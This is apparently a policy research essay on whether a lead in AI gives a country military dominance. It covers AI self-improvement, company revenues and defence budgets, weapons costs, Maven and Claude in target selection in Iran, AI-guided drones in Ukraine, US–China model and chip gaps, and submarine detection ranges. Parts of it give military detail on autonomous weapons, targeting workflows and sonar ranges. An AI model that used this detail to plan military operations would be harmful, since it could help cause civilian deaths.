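In late November the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic, saying that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The interview gave no figure for the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Google had released another model since the October report, so the pace may have changed. Still, the report's weak measured result is better evidence than an unquantified claim, particularly from an executive competing for customers.

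Part of the disagreement may be about words, since AI can be very useful to researchers without making a lead grow by itself. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Big Technology in October (*Far from RSI?*) that AI agents already work with researchers on parts of model development, but that the industry is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Pichai also said everyone was short of computing power, because the supply in 2026 depended on decisions made in 2024. Google was giving up some cloud revenue to keep enough for its own research. The shortage fits RAND's case in which hardware limits the leader, but the model leaves out the trade-off between using chips to serve paying customers and using them for research.

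Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If that is right, λ₁ is probably still negative, especially since rivals can copy what the leader discovers. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Some people in the industry expect much faster change. Most researchers interviewed for an October report by the firm Gladstone AI expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months, according to the Hindustan Times article *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

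Even if they are right, self-improvement widens the gap only if it helps the leader more than its rivals. It may have recently helped Google catch up instead. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for progress that helped Google regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic.

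## Whether wealth and cheaper engineering can quickly become arms

A country can get rich from AI without becoming better armed. The money has to pass from customers to AI companies, then to the government, and then to arms makers, and most of it never reaches the government. Each transfer takes time, and so does training the armed forces to use the new weapons.

### What the AI companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American companies that mainly sell AI, had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 billion a year at that pace. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*) and Anthropic's was $16.96 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*). The total is rough because the two have historically calculated revenue differently (Gulf News, *OpenAI regains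 momentum with record $10b quarter*). It also leaves out Google, the chip makers and every Chinese company.

SIPRI (2026) puts American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at an estimated $336 billion. The two companies' sales are therefore about a ninth of American military spending and a third of China's.

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable figure for its military spending. The official budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, or about $277 billion, according to Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026). CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* reports that the Pentagon thinks real spending may be 32% to 63% higher. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, projects $543 billion for 2026 by adding 7% a year to a high estimate for 2024. Dollar figures also somewhat understate how much China's spending buys, because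 soldiers and shipyard workers cost less there.

### Why revenue is not a surplus

A government couldn't fund arms from OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue, because the companies are already spending it. Neither had an operating profit to seize in the third quarter. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic roughly broke even, with an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion over nine months, but Sacra, a private-company research firm, attributes $94 billion of it to changes in the accounting value of financial instruments. A state that took over Anthropic would also have inherited its commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

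Suppose instead that both companies kept a fifth of their revenue as profit and paid the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%. On $108 billion of sales, the government would collect about $4.5 billion, or half a percent of its military spending. For their taxes to cover a tenth of that spending, the companies would need sales of about $2.3 trillion a year, 21 times the current pace. Both grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, and at that rate they would reach that level in two years. But Anthropic's growth has already slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter.

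A government that owned part of an AI company would raise more by selling its stake, but could do so only once. Anthropic sought a valuation of around $1.4 trillion for the public listing it planned for November 2026, according to Gulf News. At that valuation, a tenth of the company would be worth about $140 billion, or about 15% of a year's American military spending, though selling that much stock would push the price down.

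Most of the benefit from AI would probably go to the companies that use it, so a government would collect more by taxing the whole economy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its proposed defence budget of $1.07 trillion at 3.22% of GDP. At that share, a 1% larger economy would provide about $11 billion more for defence. Furman estimates that the AI boom has added 0.6% to GDP so far, which would provide about $6 billion. Raising the share to 5%, as the American president wants NATO allies to do, would provide roughly $590 billion more. For the next few years, a government's willingness to tax and borrow will probably affect its military budget far more than its income from AI will.

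Governments currently spend more on AI than they receive from it in revenue. The Trump administration's defence request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than OpenAI would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

A state could also use civilian computers for military research. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. They suggest measuring "compute mobilization latency", the time a government would need to redirect civilian computing in an emergency. A country that could do this in weeks would gain a huge research effort without having raised taxes to fund it. It would still need factories to build any weapons that came out of the research.

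### From a budget to a working weapon

In 2025 the US Congress approved roughly $150 billion of extra defence spending in a single law. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts and other obligations, and signing a contract is an early step in getting a weapon.

The committee argues that one-off sums can't fix the defence industry, because companies expand their factories only when they expect steady orders. The committee has an obvious interest in saying this, since it controls the annual budget, but the argument is convincing. A company that spends three years building a missile plant needs customers for many years afterwards, and it might not consider a windfall from AI any more dependable than one from Congress.

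Politics also slows rearmament. American forces spent all of fiscal 2025 on stopgap funding, which generally prevents them from starting new programmes. The administration's 2027 request includes $350 billion in a separate bill, of which $113.1 billion would go to expanding and modernising the defence industry. As Congress approached a shutdown deadline of 11 December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the separate bill appeared to have no way forward. Congress had not agreed on the regular budget either.

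Munitions ought to be among the easiest weapons to make in larger numbers. At the start of 2022 the United States made about 14,000 artillery shells a month. After three years of urgent demand from Ukraine, it was making about 40,000, well short of its target of 100,000. Interceptors take longer. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its annual output of the newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. Lockheed already has a working production line for this interceptor and more buyers than it can supply. Pimpale's plan for missile defence, by contrast, needs a new design and about 100,000 interceptors in space alone.

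The Senate's spending bill, summarized in *Defense, 2027*, sets aside $40.6 billion for long contracts to make more of nine existing munitions, including that interceptor. But the committee warns against using such contracts for weapons that lack a mature design or proven production, and an interceptor that AI had just designed would lack both.

Submarine production is even harder to expand quickly. The US Navy has ordered about two Virginia-class attack submarines a year since 2011, but in the early 2020s its shipyards completed only about 1.2 a year. They were short of experienced welders and fitters, and often relied on a single supplier for a part. The navy ordered the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, and by 2025 expected it to be at least a year late, even though Congress had by then spent billions of dollars on the yards and their suppliers. AI might help with drawings,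 scheduling and training, but the shipyards would still be limited by the number of experienced welders they could hire.

Much of a military budget doesn't buy weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows that the Senate bill provides $202.9 billion for service members' pay and benefits and $285.6 billion for buying weapons. If the Pentagon spent extra money in the same proportions, about 27 cents of each additional dollar would go to weapons. A government could spend a larger share on weapons for a while, but it would then have to find crews for them. An American naval officer usually serves for well over a decade before commanding a submarine.

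### The American mobilisation of 1940 to 1944

The United States has turned wealth into arms quickly before. It made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Defence spending rose from under 2% of national output to more than a third. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took around eight months to build. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, even though many workers were new to shipbuilding.

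The delays in today's programmes are partly a choice, because a sufficiently frightened government could suspend its purchasing rules, order companies to stop making cars, and pay for factories itself. Slow submarine programmes show how a country arms in peacetime, so they don't prove that a country leading in AI couldn't arm quickly.

Even so, the mobilisation took years. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and reached a rate of about one bomber an hour only in 1944. The bomber was an existing design, and British and French orders had already started to expand the American aircraft industry before the United States entered the war. A similar effort today would take most or all of the two to five years that Pimpale allows for the whole programme.

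The country also had a lot of spare capacity. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was still unemployed, and the car industry could switch to making tanks and aircraft. Modern missiles, however, depend on specialised parts that few other factories can make. A mobilisation on the scale of the 1940s would also be impossible to hide from a rival with nuclear weapons.

Mobilisation might not favour the country with the best AI. China does close to 30% of the world's manufacturing and builds more than half of its merchant ships by tonnage. Pimpale himself thinks that slower progress in AI would tend to favour China because of its industrial capacity. If both countries mobilised, the United States would need a lead in software large enough to offset China's greater manufacturing capacity.

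### Does wealth predict who wins?

The political scientist Michael Beckley has tested which kinds of wealth go with military success. His early work found that income per person mattered most. Once he accounted for it, democracy and Western culture no longer explained differences in military power, and democracy even seemed to be a disadvantage (The Wilson Quarterly, 2010).

His later book *Unrivaled* treats a country's power like a company's balance sheet. A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot, so total output exaggerates what its government can spare for a war. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of the book by other scholars, describes the simple index he uses to capture this:

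power = GDP × GDP per person

China in the 1840s shows why Beckley wanted a better measure of power than GDP. Its economy was larger than Britain's, but most of its output went to feeding its people, and Britain easily won the First Opium War. Beckley finds that his index predicts the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP alone.

If AI made one of two equal countries ten times richer without changing its population, its GDP and GDP per person would both rise tenfold, and its score on the index would rise a hundredfold. By this measure, a lead in income would matter much more than a comparison of budgets suggests.

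Beckley's index uses income per person as a stand-in for how efficiently a country fights. Historically, rich countries have usually also had skilled workers and capable organisations. A sudden windfall from AI could raise income per person without bringing either, so the resulting rise in the index would be weak evidence of greater military strength. Saudi Arabia is many times richer per person than Yemen, but years of Saudi-led bombing didn't defeat Yemen's Houthi movement.

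The result also depends heavily on the currency conversion. At market exchange rates, American GDP in 2025 was about $31 trillion and China's about $19 trillion, which gives the United States a score around ten times China's. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy is about a third larger than the American one, and the American score is only a little over twice China's. Neither conversion is obviously right for weapons, since a country may pay its soldiers local wages but buy some weapons components at world prices.

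Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, doubt that any single measure of power can work. The measures scholars have proposed tend to do badly outside the cases they were built for, because a military that is good at one kind of war may be bad at another. Their examples include Japan, which in 1938 had about a tenth of America's output but still built a navy that could challenge the United States. Japan lost, and American production was a large part of the reason. The United States later lost in Vietnam to a far poorer opponent.

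Beckley's evidence shows that wealth helps a country militarily. But it mostly concerns countries that had long been rich or poor, so it doesn't show how soon a newly rich country would become stronger.

### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Cheaper engineering could matter more than income, because a country whose weapons cost a tenth as much can buy more of them without a larger budget. Pimpale bases his forecast of a tenfold fall in costs partly on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. He divides their spending into research and development (28% to 48%), overheads such as finance, legal work and sales (21% to 22%), and production (31% to 51%). He thinks AI could do most of the work in the first two categories and some of it in the third.

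He also cites a study that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure measures how much of an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much money AI would save.

The accounts allow a simple test. Let r be the share of costs that goes on research and overheads, and p the share that goes on production. If the first falls by a fraction a and the second by a fraction b, the new cost is

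r(1 − a) + p(1 − b)

Take a company between the two, with r at 56% and p at 44%.

| Change in costs | Research and overheads | Production | Total | Overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 44 | 100 | None |
| Research and overheads fall 90%, production 20% | 5.6 | 35.2 | 40.8 | 2.5 times |
| Research and overheads become free, production falls 20% | 0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 2.8 times |
| Everything falls 90% | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10 | 10 times |

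With the same percentage cuts, total costs would fall by a factor of about 3.2 at the company that spends the least on production and about 2.2 at the one that spends the most. The 90% cut to research spending is generous because that spending includes propellant, test sites and hardware. Even if research and overheads cost nothing, production would have to become at least 77% cheaper for total costs to fall tenfold.

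Pimpale reasonably replies that production costs include parts, and the price of a part includes its maker's own research and overheads. This effect can be large, as in his example of the star tracker, whose price is mostly research and testing. If half of the production cost is parts, and their prices fall by the same proportion as the finished product's, the overall fall rises from 2.5 times to 3.4 times. It reaches ten times only if all of the production cost consists of such parts, all the way down the supply chain, which would mean that nobody in the chain spends a significant amount on factory labour, materials, energy or machines.

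Another problem with using these companies as a guide is that they are developing new rockets and building few of them, so research is a large part of each rocket's cost. Suppose a weapon costs $1 billion to develop and $1 million apiece to make. If a country buys 100, each costs $11 million, and cutting development costs by 90% lowers that to $2 million. If it buys 10,000, each costs $1.1 million, and the same cut saves only 8%. A disarming first strike would need satellites and interceptors in very large numbers, and cheaper research helps least at that scale. Large orders would reduce the price of a star tracker even without AI.

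AI might save more on defence products than on commercial ones. Pimpale points out that contractors spend heavily on documentation and have to hire from a small pool of people with security clearances, whereas a government would need to clear an AI system only once. But the government would have to accept AI-written paperwork, and contractors would have to pass the savings on. Many American defence contracts reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, so the company has little reason to cut costs.

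The best argument for a tenfold fall in cost is that AI might redesign the product instead of making the same one more cheaply. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket carries cargo to orbit for about a twentieth of the Space Shuttle's cost per kilogram, largely because SpaceX simplified designs, made more of its own parts and reused boosters. Someone reviewing the Shuttle's costs line by line would not have predicted that saving. The Shuttle was unusually expensive, though, and the saving compared with other rockets was much smaller. AI would have to find improvements of that kind in satellites, sensors and interceptors at about the same time.

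It would also have to find them quickly. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up research. If building and testing prototypes takes 30% of a programme's time, AI that did everything else instantly would make the programme only 3.3 times as fast.

A 2.5-fold fall in costs would still give a large military advantage. It would lower the cost-exchange ratio in Pimpale's illustration from 10 to about 4, provided the rival's missiles didn't get cheaper too. By SIPRI's figures, the United States spends about five times as much on its military as Russia and 2.8 times as much as China. If each country put the same share of its budget into the contest, the United States could afford to keep up with new Russian missiles but not with new Chinese ones.

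## What AI has done for armed forces, and how long a lead lasts

Armed forces can also use AI to get more from the weapons they already have, which is quicker than building new ones. The United States did this in Iran in 2026 and reportedly in Venezuela, and both sides are doing it in Ukraine. These conflicts are the best evidence so far of how AI short of AGI affects conventional military power, although its effects are hard to separate from other influences on the fighting.

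### Choosing targets in Iran and Venezuela

American forces choose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, the software puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map, where image-recognition models mark possible targets. The user picks a target, compares the weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to do this on eight or nine separate systems, moving information between them by hand.

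The best measurement of the time saved comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army corps used about 20 people to match the work of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But an exercise is easier than a war, and computers and communications had also improved a great deal in those twenty years.

AI's effect on the war in Iran is less clear. CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 325 a day after the first day. The first day is probably weaker evidence of AI's effect than the later days, because planners list targets long before a war. The number they can hit also depends on aircraft, missiles and the enemy's air defences.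 AI should matter more later, when staff have to find new targets and decide which old ones to hit again.

Accounts differ widely on what Anthropic's language model Claude did. Sources quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* said that Maven, with Claude, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that makes Maven's other parts easier to use, and notes that many of those parts are older than language models. Both could be true, since Claude might present a list that other software compiled. One unnamed official is the only source for the claim that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, which would be a fiftyfold gain in total.

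Faster targeting does not correct bad data. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed it as such about a decade after a fence had separated the two. Defense One concludes that Maven let staff process targets faster than they could check them. That is plausible, but Klare reports that officials blamed human error and that AI's role, if any, is unclear. Old maps can cause such mistakes without AI. The US government blamed them for its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

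The air campaign also failed to produce a clear victory. American forces won control of the air over much of Iran and sank much of its navy. But Iran used cheap drones and missiles to keep the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, and Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) judged the deal then under negotiation "a draw at best". Finding targets faster can also use up missiles sooner. The US Army fired its whole stock of one new missile, according to Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*.

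There is even less evidence that AI made a difference in Venezuela. American special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* relays anonymous claims that the troops used Claude through Palantir. Nobody has explained how, and Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on any specific operation. Other advantages are better documented. The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) describes months of planning and practice in a replica of Maduro's safe house. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden relied on similar preparation, long before such language models existed.

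### Drones in Ukraine

AI's contribution is easier to identify in Ukraine, where it helps small attack drones overcome jamming. A pilot usually steers these drones by radio, using video from their cameras, and the enemy can block the signal. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target and the drone's computer flies it the last 500 metres, as NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes.

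According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), a CSIS study found that units with AI guidance often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The same number of drones could then hit at least four times as many targets. The gain depends on how much jamming there is, and some units avoid jamming without AI by controlling their drones over a long fibre-optic cable.

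Manufacturers claim much more. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, told NPR that a big technological advantage "can make you 10,000 times more effective". In the test NPR watched, a drone locked onto a car on a dirt road and flew to it.

*How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) estimates that drones cause 75% to 85% of casualties near the front. AI's share must be much smaller, because many of those drones had no AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance became common on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026.

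The longer-range drones can fly 30 to 200 kilometres and attack supply lorries well behind the front. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) reports 130 such strikes in May 2026, the month Russia had its first net loss of territory in years, and argues that the campaign helped turn the war in Ukraine's favour. The timing fits that view, but Ukraine was also making far more drones of every kind, which may explain some of the change. It made about four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on course for five or six million in 2026.

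Russia has been catching up. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run AI but no radio parts for an operator to use. Such weapons may leave few records of an attack, so it is hard to establish which decisions a drone made without an operator (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In December the analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, but that their target recognition often failed (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026).

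The evidence on logistics and staff work is thinner. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. AI could save a lot of staff time in these areas, but the savings are hard to connect to the result of any battle.

### Who gains from cheap autonomous weapons

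Whether cheap drones favour the poorer side depends partly on what the defender uses to stop them. They seemed to favour it in the Iran war, where the United States and its partners fired $3.4 million Patriot missiles at Iranian Shahed drones costing about $35,000. Even if every Patriot hit, the defenders would have spent nearly 100 times as much on missiles as Iran spent on the drones they destroyed. But Ukraine makes interceptor drones for as little as $1,000, and Boot credits them and its other counter-drone technology with stopping more than 90% of Russia's Shaheds. If it took ten of these interceptors to stop one Shahed, they would together cost about 30% as much as the Shahed.

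So the same weapon can be ruinously expensive or cheap to stop, depending on what the defender has built. The United States is far richer than Ukraine but had no cheap defence against drones in service when the war began. This suggests that adapting quickly matters more than wealth, at least at first. Money matters once a country knows what to build. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine has $25 billion to $40 billion of arms-making capacity that is underused for lack of funds.

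Cheap drones also help the side trying to stop movement, usually the defender, because ships and lorries have to travel in the open while drone crews can hide. In a 2025 NATO exercise, Ukrainian drone operators simulated destroying 17 armoured vehicles and put two battalions out of action in a day. But an attacker trying to cut off supplies can benefit in the same way.

A war over Taiwan could go either way for this reason. To invade, China would have to move an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and Ukraine has shown how dangerous that could be. Ukraine has almost no conventional navy, yet its sea drones pushed the Russian fleet out of Sevastopol and then reached ships at Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles away. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons to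 delay an invasion for a month.

China would have the easier task in a blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and China could threaten tankers as Iran did in the Strait of Hormuz, but with a much larger arsenal. In the strait, insurance against war damage effectively collapsed, which left hundreds of ships stranded. Taiwan also has no land border, so allies could not send supplies overland as they do to Ukraine.

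Ukraine has had more than four years to improve its drones while fighting, but a landing on Taiwan could succeed or fail within weeks, so stocks of weapons and trained crews would have to be ready beforehand. Boot reports that the US military fielded only 16,000 drones in 2026, and that experts think it could run out of key munitions within a week of war with China. China's huge manufacturing base gives it an advantage in building up stocks. Cheap autonomous weapons probably make an invasion harder and a blockade easier, but this falls far short of giving either country military dominance.

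### Why adoption can matter more than invention

In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour. Germany concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions, gave them radios and air support, and won in six weeks.

A lead in AI could disappear in the same way. Suppose an American company releases a model in January, and the US armed forces take a year to put it into service. A Chinese company matches it seven months later, in August, and the Chinese armed forces need only four months. Chinese troops would have the technology in December, a month before American troops.

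Training is one reason some armies move faster. Bondar describes private Russian drone schools that add new models to their courses quickly and pass pilots' complaints straight to engineers. The US Army trains officers in AI too, but Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute, says graduates of its programme have worse promotion prospects than other officers, and some of them leave.

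Armies also need data from real fighting, which a better model can't replace. Ukraine has years of drone video, and The Straits Times' *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI* (2026) reports that Britain will use some of it to train its own military AI.

Procurement can delay even simple weapons. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through a programme meant to buy them quickly, but manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000. Relying on one software supplier can also cause problems. Maven used Anthropic's language model, and the Pentagon turned against the company in 2026 after it refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official said the model was hard to replace because connecting another one to classified systems takes so much work.

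Soldiers can trust AI too little or too much. Pentagon policy requires extra senior reviews for some autonomous weapons, but many people in the department wrongly thought it banned such weapons or required a person to approve each attack, according to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former Pentagon official. Too much trust is also dangerous, because an officer who approves whatever the software recommends isn't checking it.

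The Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster. It has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their release, and on 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command. The president can create it, but Congress may have to pass a law before the command can control its own budget and purchases. The Army is planning a separate command for autonomous systems and wants to field robotic artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

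Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not the superiority of one type of drone (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). The war supports that reading, but a new headquarters could as easily slow adaptation by adding another layer of approval.

China has spent the past decade on what it calls military-civil fusion, a plan to move civilian technology into the armed forces quickly. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, considers the stable relationship between China's government and its technology companies a competitive advantage. In September 2025, China paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing. But plans and parades are weak evidence that its forces can use these systems well. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks the combat experience that Russia, Ukraine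 and the United States have.

### How far behind rivals are

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In late November 2026, Ahmed reported estimates of three to six months and warned that the gap could grow to nine (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

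Percentage gaps make the race look closer, because two models can score almost the same on a test that is fairly easy for both and still differ a lot on harder work. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a test on which a Chinese model scored 81.1 in October and an American one 83.4. Ahmed gives a wider gap on another index, with scores of 65 and 47.

Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that because companies release models in jumps, an estimate of the lead in months depends partly on which two releases the analyst compares. These estimates also miss any stronger,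 unreleased models that a government might have access to.

For most countries, a more useful measure is the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that this gap had averaged four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that China's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as an American model from February.

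### How AI spreads

Much of the knowledge behind AI is public. Companies and universities publish their methods, and anyone can study an open-weight model directly. Dotterrer notes that one open repository received almost 45,000 AI papers in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dotterrer cites figures that show American institutions' share of top AI researchers falling from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. But few Chinese-origin researchers already in the United States seem to be going back. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China's rising share seems to come more from graduates staying in China than from researchers returning.

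Some companies may get secrets through theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing the company's files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

A company can also copy a model without seeing its code through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of deliberately distilling American models. Distillation is much cheaper than inventing the same abilities, but it needs a better model to copy, so it is more useful for staying close behind the leader than for overtaking it.

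Russia's example shows that a country can put AI to military use by relying on technology developed elsewhere. Bondar finds that Russia adapts open-weight models from American, French and Chinese companies for military use instead of trying to compete at the frontier of AI. Despite sanctions, more than half of the AI-related components recovered from its drones came from companies based in the United States.

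Practical experience spreads more slowly. A paper can explain how to train a model, but an army still needs people who understand both the model and the military problem.

### Whether chips keep the leader ahead

Dotterrer argues that ideas now reach rivals within months, or even weeks, so a discovery can't give a country a lasting military advantage. Advantage depends on who has the computers and skilled people to use the ideas, and on who puts those ideas into service first. He thinks the American advantage in computing is eroding. In December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and most of the world's largest AI computing clusters then relied on chips of the same generation. China can also generate more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

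Qian replies that electricity is little use without advanced chips and memory, which China still lacks. The shortage also slows research, because Chinese scientists can't try as many ideas, and it makes their companies less attractive to work for. Ahmed thinks that export controls and new defences against distillation could widen the gap.

Chips and ideas can both matter, as a rough calculation shows. Segal gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power in large clusters in May 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Dotterrer says that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. If China had access to the same methods but only a fifth of the computing, it would take about 18 months to match what the United States can do today:

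log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5 years

The measured gap is less than half that. Distillation may explain some of the difference, and a Chinese company can also concentrate its chips on one important model. On this calculation, the delay stays the same as long as the ratio stays at five to one. Adding chips keeps the leader ahead, but it lengthens the lead only if the leader's share of computing also grows.

Even if China had equally good models, the leader could run more copies of them because it would have more chips. With a fifth of the computing power, China could run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model. That might not matter much for a small program on a drone, but it could matter a lot for weapons research or searching satellite images. A country might lose its lead in AI quality within months but still be able to run several times more AI than its rival for years.

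## Whether submarines and mobile missiles can stay hidden

If a country can run more AI than its rival, it can search more satellite images and sonar recordings. The extra searching helps only if the data contain some trace of the target, and navies work hard to make sure missile submarines leave almost none.

Hiding missiles gives a government time to decide how to respond to an attack. Leaders whose missiles are all in silos may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. If they also had submarines that nobody could find, they could wait out an attack and retaliate hours or days later. A rival that could find those submarines would take that option away.

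American missile submarines spread out over tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions, defended waters near their own coasts, because their boats have been noisier and would have to slip past American allies to reach the open ocean. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) puts each country's bastions at roughly 3 million square kilometres. China would have to search whole oceans for American submarines, whereas the US Navy would know roughly where to look but would have to search among hostile ships and aircraft.

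### Listening for submarines

Radar and most other radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so navies search mainly with sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. In parts of the deep ocean, a layer of water traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles, but bastions are often too shallow for this.

Stefanick reports Chinese researchers' estimates of how far away American equipment could detect a Chinese submarine by sound in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between Japanese islands.

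| Listening equipment | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1 to 6 km | 3 to 49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5 to 63 km | 50 to 90 km |

The estimates vary so much because sound travels differently from place to place and the sea is much noisier at some times than at others. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Warming will also change how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) predicts that this will affect submarine warfare.

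Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at about 50 to 100 km, though the exact figures are secret. In the shallow Yellow Sea, a higher-frequency sonar might reach only 3.5 to 5 km. The submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has a chance to leave.

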